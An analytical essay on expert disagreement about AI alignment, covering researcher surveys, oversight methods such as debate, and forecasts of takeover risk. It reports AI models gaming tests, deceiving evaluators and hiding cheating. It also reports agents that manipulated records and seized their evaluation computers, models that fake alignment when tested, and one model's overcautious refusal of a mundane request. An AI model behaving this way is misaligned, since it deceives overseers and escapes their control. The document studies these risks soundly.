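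Respondents said how well they knew eight terms, four from machine learning and four from AI safety. One was instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals would pursue some of the same sub-goals. For example, an AI that runs a shipping company and an AI that looks for new drugs would both have a reason to avoid being switched off, because they would do worse at their jobs. Of all respondents, 63% had at most heard of the term. The figure was 58% for scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI work that people can't fully check unaided) and 33% for the alignment problem.

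In Field's survey, 21% of respondents knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, according to the detailed results. In the abstract, Field instead describes this as the share who had heard of it.

Not recognising a term is also weak evidence of not understanding the idea. In the same survey, 43% of respondents had at most heard of empirical risk minimisation, which means choosing the model that makes the smallest errors on its training data. Most machine-learning researchers do this as part of their job, even if they don't use the term. 51% of respondents agreed that advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control, which is close to the idea of instrumental convergence, a term most of them barely knew.

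Respondents then rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Their answers fell into two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think future AIs will have no goals of their own, people can always switch them off, and others overstate the catastrophic risks. People who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent expected it to develop drives for self-preservation and thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. The three occupational groups' average answers differed widely on some statements and hardly at all on others.

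| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

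The averages in the first column probably come from only seven people. Field's occupation percentages are consistent with 86 respondents, 8 of them safety researchers, and every average in that column is a multiple of one-seventh. If one of the seven had switched from "agree" to "disagree", the group's average would have moved by 0.29. Even with so few people, the gap over whether risks are overstated is too wide to be due to chance, but the gap over self-preservation could be.

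Field defined AGI as AI that does science and engineering research better than the best human scientists, which is close to superhuman AI in those subjects. So the safety researchers disagreed with everyone else about capability as well as danger. Someone who thinks current methods will never produce such a system can call the risks overstated without having any view about alignment.

The agreement in the last row is weaker than it looks. Across the whole sample, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 42% agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about. If the same people answered both questions, at least 19% agreed with both statements. Some of them may have been thinking of catastrophes that don't require AGI, such as those caused by criminals using today's models.

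### Whether knowledge leads to concern or concern to knowledge

Field suggests that scepticism about AI risk may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. Respondents who were more familiar with instrumental convergence were less likely to call the risks overstated (correlation −0.23). Of those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% thought people could always just turn an AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

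A correlation of −0.23 means that familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. The 15% figure also mixes ordinary researchers with the safety specialists. Between 20 and 26 respondents knew scalable oversight well or fairly well. None of the seven safety researchers can have agreed that people can always turn AIs off, because their average answer of 1.29 is too low. If all seven were among the respondents who knew scalable oversight, excluding them raises the 15% to a little over 20%, in a group of fewer than 20 people. Some difference remains, but the specialists, whom Field mostly recruited from a fellowship for people already interested in AI safety, account for much of it.

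Field's survey also included an experiment. Each respondent read one of four short texts, chosen at random, and then rated the nine statements again. Three of the texts warned about advanced technology, including an excerpt from Russell, and the fourth was a news article that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but not by enough to rule out chance. This is only weak evidence against the idea that knowledge quickly produces concern. The reading took less than five minutes, and only 87 people continued past it, or about 22 per text, so the experiment could have detected only a large change.

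Vael Gates spent much longer with each person, interviewing 97 machine-learning researchers in February and March 2022. Of these, 92 had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML the year before. When Gates followed up five or six months later, 51% said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. This is some evidence that longer exposure to the arguments changes minds, though there was no comparison group and people may overstate how much a conversation influenced them.

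But some researchers who don't know the literature find its main argument convincing. Gates asked the researchers what they thought of the claim that highly intelligent systems "will fail to optimize exactly what their designers intended", and that this is dangerous. Gates's example was an AI chief executive told to maximise profit without exploiting people or running out of money. Fifty-five of the researchers called the argument valid at some point in the interview, and 30 of those had never heard of AI alignment. Researchers who had heard of it were only slightly more likely to agree.

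The opposite reading, that worried people learn the vocabulary, is also plausible, since hardly anyone else would have a reason to learn it. Gates's data support this reading less than one might expect. Among the 50 interviewees who both judged the argument and said whether they would work on alignment, 32% of those who accepted the argument were interested in the work or already doing it, against 31% of those who rejected it. Gates tended not to ask people who had dismissed the arguments whether they would work on alignment, so the dismissive people who did answer were probably the more open-minded ones. The three or so interviewees who already worked on long-term safety had all accepted the argument.

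Beliefs about capability may also affect both concern and knowledge. Interviewees who thought AGI would never happen were less likely to accept the alignment argument and had little reason to read about it. In Field's survey, people who wanted AGI soon averaged 3.4 on whether we can always turn AIs off, while people who never wanted it averaged 1.8. Either group may have adjusted its beliefs to fit its wishes, or reasonably based its wishes on its beliefs. To separate these explanations, someone would have to randomly assign researchers to something like a term-long course and follow them for years.

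### How researchers answered the alignment argument

In Gates's interviews, machine-learning researchers explained why they reject the argument, which is hard to learn from a survey with fixed answers. Some said that people will solve alignment problems in the normal course of developing AI. Others expected testing to catch the faults before release, or designers to choose goals that don't cause the problem. Some said that humans have alignment problems too, or that alignment doesn't have to be perfect.

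Most of these answers are forecasts about when alignment will be solved. A researcher who expects testing to catch the faults accepts that there will be faults, and predicts that people will fix them in time. So many of the researchers who called the argument "invalid" accept that there is a problem but think alignment is easier, though they don't give a date for solving it.

Opinions also weren't very settled. Of the 95 people who answered, 58 called the argument invalid at some point and 55 called it valid, so at least 18 gave both answers in one conversation.

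About 58% of language researchers and 57% of computer vision researchers never accepted the argument, compared with 30% of reinforcement learning researchers. Reinforcement learning researchers regularly see systems earn high scores in ways nobody wanted, which may be why the argument struck them as familiar. None of the language researchers expected AGI within 50 years, and ChatGPT came out later that year. They may still be right about AGI, but working closely with language models did not lead them to expect fast progress.

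People who accepted both the alignment argument and a similar one about AIs avoiding shutdown had noticeably higher h-indexes, a measure of how often others cite a person's papers. That counts against the idea that only marginal figures take the problem seriously. But the groups by specialism were tiny, and one person categorized most of the answers without a systematic second check, so such differences could easily shrink in a larger study.

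### What specialists say about their own field

If people specialize in alignment partly because they are worried about AI, their average estimate of the danger will be higher than that of the profession as a whole. The range of their answers and their views on their own progress may be more useful than that average.

In May 2021, Rob Bensinger of MIRI surveyed people who research long-term AI risk. He sent the survey to about 117 people at organisations including OpenAI, DeepMind, MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and 44 replied. Their median estimate was a 20% chance that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been because humanity did too little technical safety research. The median was 30% for the same loss occurring because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended.

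Both figures include futures that are pleasant but fall far short of what was possible, so neither is a probability of extinction. Answers also varied widely around the medians. One person answered about 2% to both questions and another answered 98% and 96%. These people worked on the same problem and had mostly read the same arguments, so knowing the literature doesn't lead everyone to the same conclusion.

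Some respondents explained why their two answers differed. One, who gave 26% and 66%, thought researchers might solve alignment but the company that builds the decisive AI might apply the solution badly or ignore it. They also thought alignment might always reduce capability somewhat, so that careful developers would lose to careless ones, or that it might be impossible. More technical research helps little with any of these problems, and in the first, solving alignment on time does no good.

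The answers could be biased in either direction. Alarmed people may be more eager to reply, but some may also understate their concern. A commenter on *Existential risk from AI survey results* recalled feeling uneasy about answering a similar survey honestly in 2020. They put a 65% probability on things they assumed reputable colleagues would put at only 10%, and they worried about making the community look weird.

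The software company AE Studio came closer to asking which of the two dates would come first. In the spring of 2024 it asked alignment researchers whether current research was on track to solve alignment before AGI. The most common answer was "somewhat disagree". *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) also reports that respondents generally didn't expect AGI within five years. They therefore doubted that the field would be ready even though they thought it had until at least 2029. They also thought that existing research covered too few of the plausible approaches, and about two thirds supported pausing or slowing AI development.

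On a five-point scale, "somewhat disagree" could stand for a 40% chance of success or a 10% chance. About 125 people responded to AE Studio's survey, nearly all through a post on the forum LessWrong. Most were under 30 and roughly 60% had worked in the area for less than two years, although 18% led or helped to lead an organisation. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* mentions an estimate, from around 2023, of 300 full-time technical safety researchers worldwide. This does not mean AE Studio reached 40% of the field, because its respondents included many newcomers whom that estimate probably left out.

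AE Studio also had an interest in the result. It favours neglected approaches to alignment, and the case for those is stronger if researchers doubt the current ones. It did release the anonymised answers, so others can check them. The survey also predates the improvements that made Leike more optimistic in 2025, and alignment researchers might well answer differently now.

Specialists predicted each other's opinions poorly. AE Studio's respondents wrongly predicted that most of their colleagues expected AGI within five years. In 2017, Bensinger estimated that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations would see more than a 10% chance of disaster from unsolved technical problems. In his own survey, 11 of the 19 comparable respondents (58%) did. An insider's claim about what "most alignment researchers" believe therefore deserves some caution, even if it is sincere.

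Another survey, *Expert Survey* (May 2025), asked specialists to rate 105 areas of research on the reliability and security of AI by importance and tractability. It starts from the premise that the field has too few skilled people and that it is very unclear which directions would reduce risk most. That uncertainty makes it hard to predict when alignment will be solved.

### One word for several subjects

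All these surveys treat alignment as one subject, but Jha and colleagues argue that researchers use the word for three different aims, and that progress on one can set back another.

In the most ordinary sense, an AI is aligned if it reliably does the task its users or developers give it. A model that invents facts is misaligned in this sense. In a social sense, an AI is misaligned if its use creates or worsens undesirable trends in society. A recommendation system that maximises clicks exactly as its owners wish is aligned in the first sense but misaligned in the second if it makes people addicted or polarised. The third sense concerns takeover: an AI is misaligned if it steers the world towards outcomes that people don't want, perhaps while hiding its aims until nobody can stop it.

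These aims can conflict. A model that invents fewer facts is more useful and may spread less misinformation, but a researcher who worries about takeover may object that a model that understands its own situation more accurately is also better able to deceive its overseers. Similarly, training a model to keep its visible reasoning inoffensive pleases users but can also teach it to hide its intentions.

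Jha and colleagues consider the objection that such conflicts are rare in practice. They accept that some work, such as filtering harmful material out of training data, serves several aims at once. But an auditor who checks for demographic bias will learn nothing about whether a model can copy itself to another computer, and either check could satisfy a law that merely requires an "alignment audit". How often the aims conflict is unknown. One open question the paper lists is how much reducing a model's invented facts also improves the abilities it would need to scheme.

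They also infer that people who put other aims first must find a takeover implausible, since almost nobody wants one. That doesn't seem to follow. Someone could think a takeover is fairly likely and still work on discrimination, because they have no idea how to prevent a takeover but a good idea how to reduce discrimination.

Who counts as an expert depends on what alignment means. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, complained to Scientific American that AI Impacts had left the main AI ethics conferences out of its survey. This is a serious omission if alignment means avoiding harm to society, but those conferences aren't an obvious place to look for experts on preventing takeover. Roytburg and Miller found that researchers on AI ethics and on AI safety mostly cite their own side. Jha and colleagues cite this study and suggest that conferences use separate groups of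 reviewers for different kinds of alignment work. The ambiguity of "alignment" may also have affected Field's results. Of the respondents, 47% knew "the alignment problem" well or fairly well, compared with 21% for instrumental convergence, but some of the 47% may have had the everyday meaning in mind.

### Whether alignment is the right goal

Nielsen raises the more radical objection that alignment specialists may be experts on the wrong problem. He thinks the main danger is the power that superhuman AI would give to whoever has it, whether or not the AI stays under control. A deep understanding of nature leads to both medicines and weapons. If there is a cheap way to kill most of humanity, superhuman AI could help people find it much sooner.

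A well-aligned AI would refuse to help, but Nielsen doesn't expect every AI to refuse, since armies, open-source developers and people who want an AI without restrictions will build their own. He cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars of extra training made an existing open model far more helpful for producing pandemic agents.

Nielsen adds that alignment work brings the danger sooner. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the model is trained to give the kind they prefer, began as alignment research. It also made ChatGPT polite enough to be a commercial product, and ChatGPT's success drew enormous investment into the race to build more powerful AI. Nielsen concludes that many people who work on alignment at OpenAI and Anthropic have made extinction or something similarly bad more likely, though he says he desperately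 hopes he is wrong.

Some readers replied that laws, defences and better institutions can only delay the danger, while an aligned superintelligence might protect people permanently. Others thought developers could align it to avoid dangerous technology altogether. Some also pointed out that AIs already running the world's robots and infrastructure could turn on people without inventing any new weapon. Nielsen's answer to those who hope aligned superintelligence will keep people safe is that rival groups will build systems with conflicting aims unless one organisation dominates the rest, which he doesn't want either.

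His argument about acceleration is hard to assess because nobody can rerun the last decade without human feedback in training. His argument about power means that a good alignment researcher isn't automatically an authority on whether humanity will be safe, since that also depends on biology, security and government. It doesn't make alignment useless, and he grants that control over superhuman AI might well be helpful.

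### The demand for falsifiable claims

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, questions whether the specialists' warnings are scientific. She told CNN that scientific claims have to be falsifiable, "precisely to avoid the nature of religious arguments". When people suggest that AI might seize nuclear weapons, she answers that nuclear facilities have no connection to the public internet, and that whoever attacked Iran's with the Stuxnet worm had to get it in on a USB drive.

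Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning with a doctorate in microbiology, objects to the idea of an AI-made plague on similar grounds. Designs for chemical weapons are already public, but controls on materials and equipment stop most people from making them. He thinks loose talk about an unfathomable superintelligence is fine in conversation, but laws need a chain of physical evidence.

Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project replied that people already ask AI which laboratory experiments to run, so a much cleverer AI could trick someone into making and releasing a virus. Nate Soares of MIRI considers such details irrelevant. He worries about an AI that could start from almost nothing and develop its own weapons, better than the ones people guard.

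Soares's reply is somewhat persuasive, because a beginner at chess can predict losing to a grandmaster without predicting any of the moves. But the beginner knows how thousands of such games ended, and no one has seen a contest between humanity and a superhuman AI. If Soares can always answer an objection to one route to disaster by saying the AI would find another, no argument about routes can count against his view.

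Smaller claims are easier to test. Alignment researchers try to make AI models misbehave under controlled conditions so they can measure how easily deception or sabotage appears and which remedies work. They call these models "model organisms" because they study them much as biologists study fruit flies. If misbehaviour proved very hard to produce, or if remedies that worked on weaker models kept working on stronger ones, that would count against the pessimists' view. But neither result would show what happens once an AI is far more capable than its overseers.

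Khlaaf's standard applies equally to people who are not worried. Nobody can yet falsify the claim that testing will catch every dangerous fault in a superhuman AI, or that companies will solve alignment in the normal course of their work. Much therefore depends on who must supply the evidence. Xing wants it from people who propose laws, while Russell's comparison with nuclear reactors implies that companies should provide it.

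Nielsen thinks experts differ partly in how far they trust simple models and rough arguments. He compares the dispute to early climate science, in which two leading scientists, Svante Arrhenius and Knut Ångström, reached opposite conclusions about carbon dioxide because they believed different simple models. Satisfactory models began to appear only in the 1950s and 1960s, and they did not produce broad agreement until the 1980s. Nielsen expects superhuman AI to be harder to predict than the climate, because it could act in ways that nobody less intelligent can foresee.

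## Why an early solution to alignment is doubted, and the replies

In the winter of 2025–26, Jan Leike and Evan Hubinger of Anthropic agreed that nobody yet knew how to align superintelligence, although Leike was more optimistic. They disagree mainly about how much people can learn from today's models about models whose work nobody can check.

Two other veterans of the field were more pessimistic later in 2026. Paul Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, led safety at the US government's main AI agency from 2024 to 2026, and joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September 2026. In his Hinton Lectures in Toronto that November, he said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. Geoffrey Irving worked on safety at OpenAI and DeepMind, was then chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, and is now chief scientist of Resolution, a new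 alignment research organisation. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (TIME, 3 October 2026), he put the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%.

Neither man derives his number from a model. Christiano said that any figure expresses somebody's subjective opinion, and his own have changed. In September he gave a 4% chance of a catastrophic loss of control within one year and 15% within three, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026), which cites Gizmodo. In November he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the one-year risk was closer to 10% than to 1%, as quoted in Zvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026). He also said the chance of a takeover would be something like a coin flip if companies built AI as quickly and easily as they could, which he hopes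 they won't.

### Grading work that is beyond the grader

Today's methods of correcting a model rely on people understanding its work, as Hubinger also stresses in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*. If a smarter system has faults too subtle for people to notice, nobody can tell whether a change to its training helped.

In November 2025 Hubinger thought developers hadn't really met this problem. Some transcripts were so long that people wanted an AI to help read them, because the model had done a lot, but none of it was beyond human understanding. Christiano expected that to change soon. In an October 2026 interview with BetaKit, *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”*, he predicted that people would find large parts of AI development "extremely hard" to follow and would have to rely on AI systems to review other AI systems. He also said that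 human feedback, the method he helped to invent, "will probably break down at some point".

Researchers hope to keep up through scalable oversight. One version is debate, in which two AIs argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. If lies are harder to defend than the truth, the judge can reach the right answer without being able to work it out alone. In August 2026 Irving described a test of this idea to 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that runs a podcast. Beth Barnes, who later founded METR, ran the test at OpenAI with human debaters, who argued about the answers to physics problems before a judge who didn't know the answers. Barnes fixed several flaws in the procedure but got stuck on one. A dishonest debater could win with a long, complicated argument containing a mistake that neither debater could locate. The honest debater could only say that something seemed off,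 and the dishonest one would ask why nobody could point to the mistake.

Suppose such an argument has 200 steps, one of which is false, and the judge has time to check only one step. An honest debater who can't locate the mistake has to guess, with a 1 in 200 chance of being right. More capable debaters would find more mistakes, but they could also produce more complicated arguments. Irving thinks there is a good chance that every method of this kind will run into this problem once humans can no longer reliably supervise AI, and says that nobody has a good solution.

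His second example is the board game Go. A program that trains only to beat one opponent of fixed strength soon learns tricks that work on that opponent, and then loses badly to a strong player. Irving, once a good amateur, noticed that his own play got worse after too many games against weak players. In alignment training, the weak opponent is the human judge. A model can raise its score by doing better work or by becoming more convincing, and the judge can't always tell the difference.

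Leike answered this worry in 2023, when he told 80,000 Hours that evaluation is easier than generation for many tasks, including alignment research. Checking a finished sudoku, for example, takes much less effort than solving one. He is probably right about most experiments, because if an AI reports that a change to the training reduced lying, people can repeat the test. His point is weaker for claims that a method will keep working in a far more capable model, because the support would be a long argument with many parts, and the honest debaters lost to arguments of that kind.

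In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike plans to avoid the problem by aligning an AI that does research at roughly human level, so that people can still follow its work. His team had made little progress on tasks that nobody can score reliably. It guessed that the particular tasks for which it had correct answers may not benefit from reasoning, so its methods had nothing to improve. If so, the result is weak evidence either way about harder tasks.

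Other replies rely on looking inside the model. Hubinger hopes that interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, can keep supervisors' verdicts reliable. A more capable model can be better at faking good behaviour during a test, but it isn't clear that it can be better at not thinking about the fact that it is faking. Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose have argued since 2023 that developers have far more control over an AI than anyone has over a person or an animal, since they can read and alter every number inside it, and training adjusts all those numbers towards the behaviour they want. This is a real advantage, but training reinforces whatever the grader rewards, so it is only as good as the grading, and developers don't know what most of the numbers mean.

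### Penalties that favour better-hidden cheating

Because reinforcement learning rewards whatever scores well, developers can discourage only the cheating they detect.

An invented example shows when penalties work. Suppose honest work succeeds on 60% of tasks and cheating appears to succeed on 95%. An apparent success earns 1 point and a failure earns nothing. If the developer catches the model cheating, the developer takes back the point and subtracts a penalty. The table gives the average score per task.

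| Penalty | Honest work | Open cheating, caught 90% of the time | Hidden cheating, caught 10% of the time | Very well-hidden cheating, caught 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 0.60 | −0.81 | 0.76 | 0.93 |
| 3 points | 0.60 | −2.61 | 0.56 | 0.91 |
| 35 points | 0.60 | −31.41 | −2.65 | 0.59 |

With a penalty of 1 point, training eliminates open cheating but favours both kinds of hidden cheating over honest work. A penalty of 3 points makes honest work score higher than cheating that the developer catches one time in ten. To deter cheating caught one time in a hundred, the penalty has to exceed 34 points. But if the detector wrongly flags just 2% of honest work, a 35-point penalty lowers honest work's average score to about −0.11, well below the score for the best-hidden cheating. Better detection therefore helps more than harsher penalties. The danger also depends on whether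 the model happens to find a well-hidden way to cheat, because training can't strengthen a behaviour that the model never tries.

Rob Wiblin, who introduced Christiano's lectures when 80,000 Hours republished them, says their evidence shows that models penalised for cheating "sometimes" learn to cheat more cleverly instead of stopping. Christiano himself calls the available fixes "promising but partial".

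His main example is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. According to Infobae's report of the first lecture, the agents were cheating to get a good mark and manipulated records. They ended up controlling the computers that ran their own evaluation. In Wiblin's summary, the episode followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would, except that the agents didn't treat humans as obstacles and had no ambition to take over completely.

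Zvi, who largely agrees with Christiano, lists several ways a similar incident with a much stronger model could still end well. For example, the AI might get its reward and not try to control anything else, or people might notice in time to reverse the damage. He thinks many people doubt that such an incident could grow into a disaster, and that this is a key point of disagreement. Christiano told BetaKit that incidents of this kind had so far caused "very small-scale harms".

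The incident is good evidence that capable agents pursuing a high score can go far outside their task. It is much weaker evidence that training had taught them to hide what they were doing, because at least one agent wrote openly that the break-in was outside the intended scope. In this respect it resembles the misbehaviour Hubinger had described eight months earlier. The misaligned models he knew of stated their bad reasoning openly, and researchers could elicit it with invented scenarios.

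Hubinger expects this to change, partly because models are getting better at recognising tests. He also has a more speculative reason. Language models learn to imitate many characters, and reinforcement learning strengthens those that score well. A weak model that plays a scheming AI from a film does it crudely, and people notice. If it tries to behave as a real superintelligence would, it does so badly and scores poorly. More capable models can imitate a superintelligence better, so training favours that character over the one from the film. If that character is also misaligned, it may be much better at hiding it. In early 2024 he gave a 10–15% chance that reinforcement learning would select misaligned characters with catastrophic results.

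Leike replies that developers have dealt with such faults one model at a time. Models looked poorly aligned in early 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet often gamed the tests on its own code, OpenAI's o1 showed high rates of deception in evaluations, and its o3 lied a lot. Early versions of Claude Opus 4 showed record levels of deception, most of it removed by Anthropic before release. By the end of the year, models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all measured as better aligned, with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 about level with Claude Opus 4.5.

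One of Leike's results bears on hidden misbehaviour. Anthropic found that one set of training data was making Opus 4.5 much more aware of when it was being tested, and removed that data. The final model was a lot less aware of tests and a lot less misaligned. If it had been behaving well mostly because it knew it was being tested, it should have behaved worse once it recognised fewer tests. This is among the best evidence on the optimistic side, although it comes from one developer's measurements of its own model.

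Researchers have also found ways to limit the damage when cheating does occur in training. Hubinger mentions inoculation prompting, in which the model is told during training that a certain shortcut is acceptable, so that taking it doesn't teach the model to misbehave more generally. He is also less worried than he was that learning to predict text would by itself produce a catastrophically misaligned model. He lowered his estimate of that chance from 5–10% in early 2024 to 1–5% by November 2025, because much larger models still behaved like predictors without goals of their own.

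These successes all involve faults that somebody found. Leike's figures also end before the July 2026 incident, which involved another company's agents. A low average rate of misbehaviour can still include an occasional serious episode, especially when a company runs many agents at once.

### From tests to situations with no second try

MIRI's essay *The Problem* argues that AI progress won't stop at the human level, and that systems with human-level generality are likely to lead quickly to AI that far surpasses people in scientific, economic and military ability. Developers would then have little time between models whose failures are survivable and models that could kill everyone if they failed. Yudkowsky said in his TED talk that people couldn't learn from a mistake with a model of the latter kind, because they would already be dead. He called it "a large ask" to get a new scientific and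 engineering challenge right on the first critical try.

Irving's version of the argument is less absolute. He expects some kind of sudden shift as models pass from human level to superintelligence, and all the existing evidence comes from before that shift. He says that he and Amodei already disagreed about this at OpenAI in 2018 or 2019. Amodei thought that if developers trained a model on a lot of good behaviour and then made it bigger, the good behaviour would carry over.

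Irving's distrust comes partly from experience. In about 2022, DeepMind's Sparrow chatbot had learned to answer factual questions without saying racist things. After his team trained it on some poetry, it would write horribly racist poems, although it still behaved well on factual questions. Irving grants that more capable models probably generalise better, but he adds that one of Anthropic's 2026 models refused to help with a mundane question about his rental contract, apparently because it mistook the request for a cyberattack.

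People who reject this argument accept that the two situations differ, but they point out that a difference alone doesn't show that anything will fail. A machine built in America usually works in Australia, for example. Anyone predicting failure has to name the feature of the new situation that would cause it. Critics of MIRI's essay also argue that a model could start scheming well before it was able to take over the world, so techniques that prevent scheming would be tested while failure was still survivable. On this view, a gradual transition matters a great deal. One critic thought a three-year period with AIs of roughly human ability would make a takeover about three times less likely.

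A defender of the essay answers with a rough count. Suppose two dozen things change between the models that can't take over and those that can. Careful researchers see early signs of 12 and correctly imagine 6 more, which leaves 6 that nobody prepared for. This count doesn't settle the matter, because the risk also depends on how likely each surprise is to break the safety method. If each of the 6 has an independent 20% chance of breaking it, the method has a 74% chance of failing. If each has a 2% chance, the method has an 11% chance of failing. Nobody has measured how likely each surprise is to break the method, and different guesses about this probably account for much of the disagreement between MIRI and its critics.

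According to his interviewer, Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind once argued that developers would mostly train models on tasks lasting a week, or a month at most, so the models wouldn't learn to take over the world, which would take longer. Irving thinks this confuses the length of a plan with the length of its steps. A model that can draft a plan in a week and carry out each step in under a week can pursue a goal for years.

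Hubinger worries most about training on long tasks, which he thinks could make a model permanently misaligned. Enough of this training would produce an agent with lasting goals of its own. Such an agent would have a reason to behave well during training, because good behaviour stops developers from changing its goals. Its score would then no longer depend on those goals, so training could not correct them and they could drift anywhere. He wants to study this problem before it appears in practice, using "model organisms", which are AI models that researchers deliberately make misaligned.

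Irving also takes a hopeful possibility seriously. If a model is good enough when it passes the human level, and helps supervise its own further training, it might correct small errors and become steadily better behaved. He doesn't know whether current methods get close enough. He describes the companies' plans as a mixture of training for good character, AI supervision of AI, and close monitoring, and says the mixture "could work" but that nobody has a strong argument that it will.

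### Research that has to happen in order

Nate Soares used invented numbers and the history of physics to argue that some alignment research can't be sped up by hiring more people. Barnes's debates are a small, real example of such research. She couldn't have assigned a team to each flaw at the start, because each one appeared only after she had fixed those before it. Her rounds were quick until the last flaw, which remains unsolved years later. A larger staff might have reached that flaw sooner, but it isn't obvious that they would have solved it.

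Many researchers plan to get as far as they can on alignment with today's methods and then have AI do the rest. Hubinger supports this plan, but thinks people must work on the hard parts now, since otherwise they won't know what to ask the AI for or how to judge what it produces. He also worries that they might reach the hard parts during a race, with too little time left for even an AI that is good at research to finish.

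One answer is to pursue many approaches at once. Resolution plans to work in six areas, from learning theory to philosophy, and Irving doesn't expect all of them to succeed. Christiano's Alignment Research Center is developing a theoretical backup in case today's methods fail completely, and he told BetaKit that its chance of success is closer to 10% than to 50%. If six projects each had an independent 10% chance of success, there would be a 47% chance that at least one succeeded.

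That calculation is probably too optimistic, because the projects share obstacles. For instance, the flaw that Barnes found could undermine several methods of oversight at once. Success in one area also might not solve alignment. Irving would count it as a success to show that one training method fails in a simplified setting and another works, but companies would then have to test that result on their own systems.

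Leike's success with simple changes to the training data is evidence for an early solution, since a large team can divide up such work. But if solving alignment in the general sense requires new theory, fast progress on current models is little evidence of how long that theory will take.

Companies may also lack time to use a solution they already have. Irving thinks the training methods that work for alignment may be slower and more expensive than those that don't, perhaps by a factor of two to ten. A company in a close race would find it hard to accept the delay and expense.

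### No result that would end the argument

Irving argues in TIME that several basic disputes about AI will stay open until it is too late to change course, so people have to act without settling them. He means his 50% to express this uncertainty. Christiano has a more practical version of the worry, telling Patel that companies' risk assessment and governance are probably not mature enough for them to notice when things start to go wrong and respond properly.

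Theory doesn't provide a test either. Researchers can model a superintelligent AI mathematically and ask whether a given form of oversight would work on it, but Irving says nobody can yet prove that any method in use would work, even in a simplified model. Experiments are limited by today's models, whose accuracy in debates with each other drops sharply after a couple of exchanges, while people can debate for hours. A failed AI debate today may therefore show only that the models are too weak, and a successful one would not test the long arguments that cause problems.

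Leike can reply that engineers seldom have one final test, and that alignment researchers now have several partial ones. Auditing agents measure how production models behave. Automated attacks measure how well a company's safeguards would contain a model that tried to cause harm. For other research, his team could write a detailed marking scheme, see how an AI researcher exploits it, and revise it until it becomes hard to exploit. These measures have clearly been useful, since Anthropic used them to find and remove faults.

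Audits can also show that alignment hasn't been solved, which makes them more informative than critics sometimes allow. If a company's models fail one, it knows it has more work to do. It is harder to decide what a pass means for the next model. Hubinger thinks developers will eventually need a training procedure they trust in advance, even though they can't follow everything that happens in it or reliably check the result. He suspects the strongest evidence for such a procedure will come from trying it first on model organisms. Whether that evidence would be enough is a matter of judgement, and he and Yudkowsky would probably disagree.

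People might not feel safe even if they agreed that alignment research was going well. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who resigned from Google DeepMind in 2026 over its contract with the Pentagon, thinks the technical work is going better than expected. Yet he puts the chance of doom at 25%, according to Shapira's *Google DeepMind AI Safety Researcher Who Just RESIGNED Says P(Doom) is 25%*.

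### OpenAI's four-year goal

OpenAI made the best-known attempt to set a deadline for solving alignment. In July 2023 it gave its new Superalignment team four years to align superintelligent AI and promised the team 20% of the company's computing power. Leike and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, led the team. Leike thought the plan was "pretty likely going to work", partly because people themselves would have to align only the next generation of models.

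The team's main publication, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, appeared that December. Nobody could yet study people supervising a superhuman AI, so the researchers had a weak AI model supervise a stronger one. The weak model labelled examples, with many mistakes, and the strong model trained on those labels. The researchers wanted to know whether the strong model would copy the mistakes or work out what the labels were meant to show. Leike's team at Anthropic still uses the measure from this work, which is called performance gap recovered:

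performance gap recovered = (S − W) / (C − W)

- W is the weak supervisor's own score.
- S is the strong model's score after training on the weak supervisor's labels.
- C is the strong model's score after training on correct answers.

Suppose the weak model scores 60%, the strong model trained on its labels scores 72%, and the same strong model trained on correct answers scores 80%. Training on the weak model's labels has then recovered 12 of the 20 missing points, or 60% of the gap. In the experiments, the strong models usually outperformed the weak models that supervised them. They recovered much of the gap on ordinary language tasks, but far less when predicting which chatbot answers people would prefer.

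This gave some support to the hope that a model can be better than its teacher. But the researchers could calculate C only because they knew the correct answers. People supervising a model on questions that no human could answer could not tell whether it had recovered 90% of the gap or 10%. The strong models also had no reason to deceive their supervisors. In a second line of work, published in 2024, Leike and colleagues trained AI critics to help people find bugs in code. This addresses the grading problem more directly, in a subject where people can usually confirm a bug once somebody points it out.

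Leike and Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024, and the company dissolved the team. Leike said when he resigned that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. He went on to do similar research at Anthropic.

OpenAI set July 2027 as its deadline for solving alignment and promised a fifth of its computing power to the work, but it dissolved its Superalignment team after ten months. Forecasts of an alignment date that rely on a company's plans should allow for the chance that the company will abandon them. The team's end isn't evidence that the four-year goal was technically impossible, because OpenAI stopped early and the deadline still hadn't passed as of November 2026.

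### How much time people ask for

Few researchers say how long alignment will take. Those who give a number often mean the time needed for something else.

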